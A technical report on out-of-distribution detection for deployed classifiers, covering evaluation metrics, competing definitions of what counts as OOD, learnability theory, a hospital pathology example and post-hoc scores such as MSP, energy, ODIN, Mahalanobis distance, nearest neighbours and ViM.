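# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed machine learning models: methods, benchmarks and how to choose a detector

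## What out-of-distribution detection is and what a detector can be asked to catch

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a deployed machine learning model that come from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). A detector computes a score for each input separately and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator set beforehand. In this report, a high score means an unusual input, though many papers use the opposite sign. When an input is flagged, the system around the model can withhold the prediction, refer the case to a person or raise an alarm.

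Engineers normally build and test a model as if all its later inputs will be in-distribution (ID). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), calls this the closed-world assumption. In one of its examples, the assumption fails because users upload selfies to a food classifier. The survey dates the name "OOD detection" to 2017, though statisticians had already been looking for outliers for decades.

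### Why a classifier can be confident when no answer is right

Take a neural network that sorts photographs into $K$ classes. Its inner layers turn the image into a vector of activations, the features, and a final layer turns the features into $K$ raw class scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

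A classifier's softmax probabilities are positive and add up to one whatever the image shows. Unless engineers build in an output for "none of these", one of the known classes always gets the highest probability. In a network with two classes, logits of 6 for "truck" and 1 for "car" give "truck" a probability of 0.993, and any image that produces those logits gets the same result, wherever it came from.

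A classifier trained only on cars and trucks can label a photograph of a dog a truck with high confidence (the largest softmax probability), rather than giving each class a probability near one half. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Training strengthens the features that separate cars from trucks, so if the dog happens to match some features typical of trucks, the truck logit rises. No dog appeared in training, so the network was never corrected for this behaviour. Conversely, a pickup that sits between the two classes can get low confidence although it is an ordinary input.

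*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, uses a classifier that names the surgical instrument in video frames from human gallbladder operations. When the classifier labelled in-distribution frames "grasper", the mean probability it gave that label was 79%. When it gave the same label to frames of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, the mean was 94%. A rule that flags low confidence would therefore do worse than chance at telling these two groups of frames apart.

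### Neighbouring tasks

Several older research areas have nearly the same aim as out-of-distribution detection, and papers sometimes mix up their names. Anomaly detection defines what is "normal" and treats all normal data as one class. For example, Yang and colleagues describe a "not-hotdog" detector, which doesn't need to distinguish French hotdogs from American ones. An anomaly may be a surface defect on the right kind of object or a different kind of object. Li and colleagues point out that it may also be a rare sample from the training distribution, in which case the distribution hasn't changed.

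Novelty detection looks for new classes, usually to collect examples for further training rather than to reject them. Open-set recognition also requires classifying the known classes correctly. If a system learns the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then meets 6 to 9, a novelty detector only has to separate the new digits from the old, while an open-set system must also identify each old digit. For classification, OOD detection is nearly the same problem as open-set recognition, though Yang and colleagues define OOD detection to include a wider range of tasks and methods. Outlier detection, unlike the other three, has no split between training and deployment. The analyst has the whole dataset and looks for the examples that do not fit.

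The distinctions matter mainly when reading papers. Methods published as anomaly detection usually don't use class labels, which helps an operator who has none.

### How to measure a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the same quantity with the sign reversed:

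$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{out}} > s_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{in}})$$

For example, if two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.4 and three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, there are six pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input at 0.7 scores higher than all three ID inputs, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

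AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. If 950 of 1,000 ID images and 60 of 200 OOD images score below the threshold and are accepted, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", with ID as the positive class.

Precision-recall area depends on that choice of positive class. With OOD as positive, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the area summarises the trade-off between them. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each positive in the ranking. For the five scores above, this gives 0.83 with OOD as the positive class and 0.92 with ID as the positive class. The area also depends on the proportion of OOD to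 ID inputs. If each ID score is repeated ten times, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the OOD-positive area falls to 0.58 because more ID inputs now rank above the second OOD input. This effect is strong in deployments where OOD inputs are rare. Papers differ in which version of the area they report, and Gutbrod and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two.

### Three things a detector might catch

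All these measures require test inputs already labeled as ID or OOD. Researchers assign these labels in at least three ways.

A detector can be asked to catch **new classes**. An input is then OOD if its true class is absent from the training labels, which is called semantic shift. The model cannot be right on such an input, so flagging it never discards a correct answer. A new class is near OOD if it resembles the training data and far OOD if it hardly does. For a classifier of dividing cells in tumour slides, another type of tumour is near OOD, and cervical cells in a different stain are far OOD.

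Even this definition is ambiguous in some cases. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found that an earlier benchmark used "pastry dough" as a new class, although its training labels already included "dough". Viola and violin are distinct classes, but human labellers cannot reliably tell them apart in photographs. If a network has learned only dogs and vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unfamiliar sort of animal. The three researchers spent 20 hours picking 637 classes by hand to get a cleaner test set.

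**Changed conditions.** Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the correct label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The paper also lists two changes that are easy to confuse with covariate shift. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each looks the same as before; in concept shift, the inputs stay the same and the correct labels change. A detector that scores one input at a time is the wrong tool for either label shift or concept shift. Under concept shift, $p(x)$ is unchanged, so the inputs contain nothing for the detector to detect.

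**Inputs the model will get wrong.** Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that operators of safety-critical systems really want to catch the model's errors, and that the other two targets are stand-ins for this one. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, and require the monitor to reject every input outside it. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the network changes which inputs the monitor should reject.

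They illustrate the problem with the usual definition by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 94% on the originals and fell to 80%, 55% and 38% at three increasing levels of brightness. Any choice of the level at which the images become OOD is arbitrary, and rejecting the images at the first level would discard four correct answers for every error it stopped.

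Guérin and colleagues also tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. Across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs, they used the known source of each test image to simulate a detector that flags all OOD images and no ID images. When the OOD data were new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The errors it missed were on ID images, all of which it accepts. With changed conditions or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct predictions.

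The choice of target can also change which methods rank highest. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that studies of error detection agree that no modern detector beats the simplest baseline, which flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability. A ranking based on detecting new classes is therefore a poor guide for an operator who wants to catch errors.

### One new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find mitotic figures (dividing cells) in digitised tumour slides, then buys a scanner from another manufacturer. The patients, tissue and classes stay the same, but the images' colour and sharpness change a little. Say the classifier correctly labels 850 of 1,000 cell images from the new scanner.

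A perfect detector of new classes flags none of the 1,000 inputs, so it lets through all 150 errors. A perfect detector of changed conditions flags all 1,000, so it also discards 850 correct answers. A perfect detector of errors flags only the 150 errors. Each would score poorly if tested on either of the other two targets.

How much a change of scanner matters depends on what one measures. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts*, Thiringer and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on each of five devices, so only the device varied. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports that the models in that study still ranked cases about as well as before, but their probabilities shifted, so a fixed cut-off catches a different share of the true cases. In that situation, it makes more sense to move the cut-off than to reject usable images. But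 the same paper also reports that mitosis classifiers lose accuracy on unseen scanners, and *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) treats the tendency of such models to pick up scanner hardware and laboratory procedure as a risk in clinical use. A hospital therefore cannot assume that images from a new scanner are safe.

Researchers disagree about whether changed images of known classes should count as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) holds that a model ought to generalise beyond its training data, and that a benchmark which counts these images as OOD contradicts that aim. Gutbrod and colleagues answer that medical training data are often too scarce for robust generalisation, so detecting the change can be more useful than trying to make the model robust to it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that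 some changes make the question unanswerable from the image, even though the set of labels stays the same. A correct label on such an image is luck and should not be trusted. This is also an objection to the error target, since a monitor judged only on errors gets no credit for stopping a lucky guess. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) finds that some studies count every changed image as ID, some count every one as OOD, and some decide by whether the model's prediction is correct.

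The two camps seem mostly to have different changes in mind. A classifier trained on X-rays may cope well with low-contrast X-rays and fail on CT scans. Under the strict definition both are covariate shift, because the disease labels are the same. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from MRI and had CT scans of the same subjects. The labels carried over, but CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly, so they classed the CT scans as near OOD. "Covariate shift" is too broad to serve as a target, so an operator has to list the individual changes a detector should catch. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues that risks and remedies differ between changes of the same formal type.

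An operator who has chosen which shifts to catch cannot count on a detector to follow that choice. On photographs, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that modern detectors react more to changed appearance than to new classes. Zooming in on an ostrich did not change the model's prediction, but it moved the image by nearly 40% in the rankings of two detectors. By contrast, when Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detectors on cell images from unfamiliar scanners, 23 had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61, which is close to chance. The other reached 0.99. It uses early layers of the network, which capture colour and edges, and its developers' procedure includes tuning on examples of both ID and OOD data.

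### What theory rules out

No score can catch every kind of out-of-distribution input, so the choice of target is still necessary. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for any score, even one computed with exact knowledge of the training distribution $P$, there is some other distribution $Q$ on which the score does no better than guessing at any threshold. The proof needs one mild assumption, that inputs with the same score are not all identical.

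A small example shows why. Suppose $P$ produces four inputs, a, b, c and d, equally often, and a detector scores a and b at 0.2 and c and d at 0.8. Suppose $Q$ produces only a and c, half the time each. Under both distributions, half the scores are 0.2 and half are 0.8, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, even though $P$ and $Q$ differ. A score reduces an input with many dimensions to one number, and the detector can't catch any difference between the distributions that this reduction removes.

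The result applies only to decisions on single inputs. Someone who saw twenty inputs in a row without a b or a d would be nearly certain that something had changed. And in the toy case every input from $Q$ could also have come from $P$, so it is hard to see what harm a flag would prevent. Zhang and colleagues prove separately that perfect detection is impossible whenever OOD inputs can fall where ID inputs fall. If the two never overlap, the exact probability density of the training data separates them perfectly, but nobody has the exact density, and they trace well-known failures of density models to small errors in estimating it. The theorem shows that comparing detectors is meaningless until somebody specifies which OOD inputs matter, but it does not show that a given detector's blind spot contains anything a hospital will meet.

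Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked about training procedures rather than fixed scores. Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD inputs in deployment. The risk of a decision rule $h$, its expected loss, is then

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its risks on ID and OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable, for a given collection of ID and OOD distributions, if a single procedure that receives only ID examples gets as close as one likes to the best available rule as the examples accumulate. It must do so for every pair in the collection, at a rate that holds for all of them.

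The answer is no for the collection of all possible pairs, as long as the procedure has more than one way of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged. The procedure uses neither the OOD data nor $\alpha$, so its expected risk is a straight line when plotted against $\alpha$. Suppose one rule is perfect on ID inputs, another is perfect on OOD inputs, and the two kinds of input overlap. The lowest achievable risk is then zero at both ends of the plot but above zero in between, since every rule errs on some of the shared inputs. A straight line cannot stay close to those values at every $\alpha$, so the procedure cannot always get close to the lowest achievable risk.

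Fang and colleagues show that learning still fails over the collection of all non-overlapping pairs when three conditions hold: every input is flagged by at least one available rule, some rule accepts infinitely many inputs, and the family of rules has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the last condition. The 2024 extension of the paper proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so switching to that metric does not solve the problem.

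A detector based on nearest neighbours provably succeeds in the limit if OOD inputs always keep some minimum distance $\tau$ from ID inputs, the input space is closed and bounded, and the known classes are themselves learnable. The minimum distance represents far OOD in this theory. In some near-OOD tasks, ID and OOD inputs may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible in those tasks.

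Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of examples needed vary between pairs of distributions. They showed that even under this definition, it isn't enough to assume that the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A minimum gap between the two is enough, and so is a sufficiently smooth density on either side. If the ID region also has a bounded diameter, either condition is enough for the stricter definition, where one number of examples must work for all pairs. A convex ID region is not enough by itself in two or more dimensions.

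Their general procedure accepts an input only if no admissible OOD distribution could have produced it, given the training examples. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example. An operator cannot determine $\tau$ from ID examples alone, because it describes the OOD data.

These theorems are worst-case results over large collections of distributions, so a detector can still do well on particular benchmarks. A hospital has one ID distribution and a short list of things that might go wrong. Writing down that list supplies the kind of assumption that, under the theorems, any guarantee requires.

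### A specification for one deployment

The European aviation regulator EASA asks developers to state the operating conditions for which they designed a machine learning component, known as its operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put a check of those conditions alongside two other monitors, one for inputs that meet the conditions but depart from the training data, and one for inputs outside the model's scope. Checking the operating conditions is a useful first step for the hospital because it removes much of the scanner problem. If the slide file records the scanner model, a one-line check catches a new device more reliably than any score, and the detector can be used for changes that the file header doesn't record.

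The specification below for the mitosis classifier uses illustrative figures. A pathology department would set its own, based partly on how many flagged images its staff can review. The test sets need to be large enough to show whether a detector meets the limits. For example, 20 misses among 200 examples give an estimated miss rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%.

| Item | Entry |
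|---|---|
| Model and use | Sorts small cell images from breast tumour slides into mitotic figure, lookalike or neither; one stain; scanner A |
| Conditions to check without a score | Scanner model, stain and tissue type, from the slide's records. Slides from an untested scanner go to a pathologist until the classifier has passed a labelled test on that scanner |
| Target of the detector | Images on which the three-way question has no reliable answer: cell types absent from training, and images too degraded to judge. A change of scanner alone is not a target |
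| Examples to flag | Cervical cells filed as breast tissue; folded tissue; pen marks; severe blur |
| Examples to accept | Slightly pale staining; scanner B after its test; cells that pathologists themselves find ambiguous |
| Acceptable misses | At most 10% of the images to flag overall, and at most 20% of any one kind |
| Acceptable false flags | At most 2% of ordinary images |
| Errors outside the target | Wrong answers on ordinary images; the department tracks these in a separate audit |
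| Available ID data | 20,000 labelled training images; 2,000 more as a calibration set for the threshold; another 2,000 for the final test |
| Available OOD data | 200 test images of each kind to flag; none of tumour types that the hospital has yet to meet |
| Available data on the new scanner | 300 slides scanned on both A and B, with labels |

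## Scores computed from a trained classifier

Engineers can add a post-hoc detector to a trained classifier without changing its weights. The detector reuses numbers that the classifier already computes. It requires a little extra arithmetic for each input and, for some scores, statistics collected beforehand from the training data. The hospital could keep its mitosis classifier unchanged and compute a score alongside each prediction.

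Let $h$ be the vector of $d$ features for an input $x$. The final layer computes the $K$ logits as $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ holds that layer's weights and $b$ its biases. As before, a higher score $s(x)$ means a more unusual input.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

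$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The maximum softmax probability can detect OOD inputs if the classifier is less confident on them than on ID inputs, even if its confidence is high on both. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%, but it was usually more confident about real digits, so the AUROC was 0.90. The score did much worse on inputs close to the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles had a mean confidence of 93% on words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

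MSP also flags ordinary inputs whose exact class is hard to determine. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger measured this effect on 56 image classifiers of the same design in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026). On average, MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ID images with an AUROC of only 0.68. Flagging misclassified images is useful if the detector is meant to catch the model's errors, but it causes false alarms if the detector is meant to find only new classes.

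The problem grows with the number of similar classes. A classifier that knows dozens of dog breeds may divide its probability among several of them for a perfectly ordinary dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the largest logit, a score usually called MaxLogit:

$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

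Replacing MSP with the maximum logit (MaxLogit) made almost no difference with ten classes, where average AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.902. On a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, mean FPR95 fell from 53% to 37%, but most of that gain came from synthetic images such as coloured blobs. On photographs of new kinds of scene, the closest of the five test sets to the training data, FPR95 was 88% with MSP and 89% with MaxLogit. MaxLogit also works for classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. MSP has no natural definition for these classifiers because their outputs don't have to add up to one.

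The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP ignores their overall level. Take two inputs with logits $(8, 1, 0)$ and $(4, -3, -4)$. Subtracting 4 from each of the first three numbers gives the second three, and the softmax cancels the difference:

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.9988$$

MSP gives the two inputs the same score. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the level by taking the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

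$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

The log-sum-exp is 8.00 for the first input and 4.00 for the second, so the energies are −8.00 and −4.00, and the second input is treated as more likely to be out-of-distribution. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of small photographs had a confidence of 1.0 on an ID image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

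Energy and MaxLogit are close relatives, because

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\max_k z_k + \log \max_k p_k$$

When one class dominates, the last term is nearly zero and the two scores agree. They differ when several logits are high. For logits $(8, 8, 0)$, the top probability is about 0.5, so the input looks very unusual under MSP. The maximum logit is the same as for $(8, 1, 0)$. The energy is −8.69, lower than for $(8, 1, 0)$, so the input looks more ordinary than one with a single dominant class. That is correct for a pickup that resembles both a car and a truck, but an OOD object that shares features with both classes would get the same low energy.

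Liu and colleagues found that, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, energy reduced average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 51% to 33%, though AUROC fell slightly on two of the six, textures and house numbers. They also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution, whereas softmax confidence does not. But the usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every logit for an input rises or falls by the same amount. Two networks with identical predictions and loss can therefore assign quite different energies to the same image. Energy works to the extent that training produces larger logits for familiar inputs, and an operator has to check this for each model.

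Both MaxLogit and energy fail on OOD inputs that contain strong evidence for a known class. They can also flag ID inputs with faint evidence, such as a small or pale cell, even if the classifier classifies them correctly. Logits below the maximum may hold further information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the maximum with other high logits chosen for each model and reported a 6.73% lower FPR95 than MaxLogit on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

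None of these three scores requires fitting data, and all three add negligible computation. The last two require the logits. If a vendor's interface returns only probabilities, the operator can't recover the level of the logits and so can't compute those two scores.

### ODIN

ODIN keeps the maximum softmax probability but changes two things before computing it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature $T$:

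$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They then nudge every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, run the network again and score the altered image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

At a high temperature such as $T=1000$, the top probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. At $T=1$ it depends mostly on the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for truck, while an OOD image has 8, 5 and 5. At $T=1$ their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.91, so the OOD image wrongly scores higher. At $T=1000$ they are 0.3344 and 0.3340, so the dog photograph scores higher. Liang and colleagues observed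 this pattern in real networks. A dog's logits were high for dog and cat and far lower for vehicles, whereas an OOD image could have one high logit and the rest close together.

Changing the temperature can't separate the logits $(8, 1, 0)$ and $(4, -3, -4)$, because the gaps within each are the same and so their softmax probabilities match at any $T$. The small change to the pixels might separate them. It raises the log of the top probability by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of that log probability's gradient with respect to the pixels, and Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

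In one test by Liang and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped images from Tiny ImageNet as OOD, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But they had chosen $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 other images from the same OOD dataset, and they repeated this for each dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images matters little, but the procedure still assumes that an operator has some OOD examples. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for $\varepsilon$ to avoid needing them. ODIN improved very little on MSP when the OOD images were new classes from the same source as the training data. After Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, FPR95 on the other 20 classes was 84.1% with MSP and 81.1% with ODIN.

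The running cost is also higher. Each input takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

### Distance from the training features

The mitosis classifier has three logits but may have a thousand or more features. The features can change without changing any of the logits that the final layer computes from them, so a score computed from the features can detect differences that a logit score cannot.

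Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input lies from the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training data. The engineer runs the labelled training set through the network once and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class. Then the engineer subtracts from each example its class mean and computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes together. The score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

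$$D_k(x) = (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k D_k(x)$$

Consider a single class with its mean at $(0,0)$ and two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

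The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. The second is four standard deviations from the mean, along a direction where the training data hardly vary.

The method models each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such classes would lead to a softmax classifier, but other distributions can lead to one too. They also found that choosing the class with the nearest mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance, is about as accurate as the original network, which is some evidence that the Gaussian assumption fits the networks they tested.

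Lee and colleagues' strongest results also depended on adding a small change to the input, as in ODIN, and a weighted sum of distances from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, FPR95 was 45% for the last layer alone and under 4% with both additions, compared with 13% for ODIN. They fitted the layer weights on validation samples, though they say ID data alone are enough to tune the method. Later work mostly uses the last layer without either addition, so the best original results do not describe the version an operator is likely to find in a software library.

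Feature distance can still detect OOD inputs when scores computed from logits fail. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested several detectors on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, using the image's similarity to each class name as a logit. On ordinary photographs with plants and animals as the OOD set, energy had an AUROC of 0.99 and Mahalanobis distance 0.93. On colorectal tissue, with some tissue types as ID and others as OOD, energy had an AUROC of 0.44 and MSP 0.30, both worse than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.80. On tissue from another source, however, Mahalanobis distance had only 0.54. CLIP is a general-purpose model, so a classifier trained on tissue might behave differently.

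#### Near OOD and the relative distance

Mahalanobis distance is often weak on near OOD. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem by splitting the distance into separate directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along direction $j$ (an eigenvector of $\Sigma$) and $l_j$ is the input's displacement from the class mean along it, then

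$$D_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Each direction adds 1 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance of the training data, whether or not it helps separate ID from OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Ren and colleagues found that the OOD images were farther out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts for both groups, which masked much of the difference.

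Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term. $D_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian that the engineer fits to all the training features, ignoring the labels:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k \big(D_k(x) - D_0(x)\big)$$

In a direction where all the classes look alike, $D_k$ and $D_0$ contain nearly the same term, so subtraction removes it. In a direction where the class means differ, the background Gaussian is wider than each class, so part of the distance remains. The subtraction raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR pair. With features from a pretrained language model, it raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 on customer requests to a virtual assistant.

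After fine-tuning on the assistant data, however, both versions scored 0.98. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative directions, leaving less for the subtraction to correct. On a genomics task, though, the relative version was still far ahead after fine-tuning. Another repair is to adjust the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised average AUROC on near-OOD tests from 0.69 to 0.80.

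Subtracting the background can hide an input that is unusual only in features that don't distinguish the classes. If the second feature has the same mean and variance in every class, the background term for the earlier point $(0,2)$ is also 16. The relative score is then 0, and the detector treats the input as ordinary even though it is four standard deviations from anything in the training data. A pen mark on a slide could plausibly produce this kind of change, because it has little to do with the differences between cell types.

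#### Feature length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a different weakness, which comes from the lengths of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, Gaussian feature vectors from one class should have about the same length. In many modern image classifiers, lengths instead vary widely, both within and between classes. The shared covariance then fits badly, and the score depends largely on length, so long vectors look OOD and short ones look ID, whichever they actually are. When Müller and Hein shortened the feature vectors of OOD images, detection got worse.

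This explains why the detector wrongly accepts plain black or single-colour images. They cause little activity in the network, so their feature vectors are short. The detector might accept a badly blurred cell image for the same reason.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, during both fitting and use:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

After normalising the features, one computes the means, covariance and distance as before. On one classifier, plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, while the normalised version failed none. FPR95 on a hand-checked set of new classes fell from 58% to 31%. Normalisation lowered average FPR95 on 41 of 44 ImageNet models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a procedure that already produced feature lengths close to those expected under the Gaussian assumption.

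Normalisation also maps $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$ to the same vector, so Mahalanobis++ cannot detect an OOD input that differs from the training data only in the length of its feature vector.

All three versions need labelled training features. The covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are more examples than features. With 1,024 features, the hospital's 20,000 training images would be enough, and the fitted matrix would take about 4 megabytes.

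#### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the length-normalised features of the training set, finds the $k$-th closest one to the new input, and uses the distance to it:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The $k$-nearest-neighbour score needs no class labels, but the choice of $k$ determines which rare inputs count as normal. If $k$ is 50 and the training set has only 30 images of an unusual but legitimate cell type, the fiftieth neighbour of a new cell of that type must be some other kind of cell, so the score may be high. A small $k$ avoids this, but a handful of pen marks left in the training data could make later pen marks look ordinary.

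Storing 20,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about 80 megabytes. For much larger collections, approximate search keeps the time per query to milliseconds, according to the paper. Fang and colleagues' guarantee for nearest neighbours is of limited use here because it requires a gap between ID and OOD inputs, and a network can map two visibly different images to almost the same features. When that happens, no distance between features will separate them, even after retuning $k$ or $\Sigma$.

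### Combining features and logits

Some OOD inputs have unusual features but ordinary logits, and others the reverse. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced virtual-logit matching (ViM), a score that uses both features and logits. *In or Out?* (2023) sets out the calculation.

The engineer first moves the origin of the feature space to the point where the logits are as close as possible to zero. The engineer then finds the principal space, which is spanned by the $D$ directions along which the training features are largest. These are the leading eigenvectors of $F^\top F$, where each row of $F$ is the feature vector of one training example, measured from the new origin. For a new input, the residual $r(x)$ is the length of the part of its feature vector that is perpendicular to the principal space.

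The residual and the logits are on different scales, so ViM multiplies the residual by a constant that makes the averages match on the training set:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

The product $\alpha r(x)$ then joins the real logits as if it belonged to an extra class, "none of these". The score is the softmax probability of that class:

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

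For the logits $(8,1,0)$ from earlier, the ViM score is 0.007 with a virtual logit of 3 and 0.73 with a virtual logit of 9, although the classifier's own output is the same in both cases. Rearranging the formula shows that ViM ranks inputs by $\alpha r(x) + s_{\text{energy}}(x)$, which is the energy score plus a penalty for features outside the principal space.

ViM needs training features but no class labels, and each new input requires one extra projection. It relies on OOD inputs either leaving the principal space or having low logits, and it misses those that do neither. It could well miss near-OOD inputs this way, because in the CIFAR comparison by Ren and colleagues, the informative differences lay in the directions with the most variance, which are roughly the ones that the residual leaves out.

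### Reshaping the features before scoring

ReAct, ASH and SCALE alter the feature vector, pass it through the final layer again and compute an energy score from the new logits. The classifier's prediction can still come from the unaltered features. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods together because their final readout is the same.

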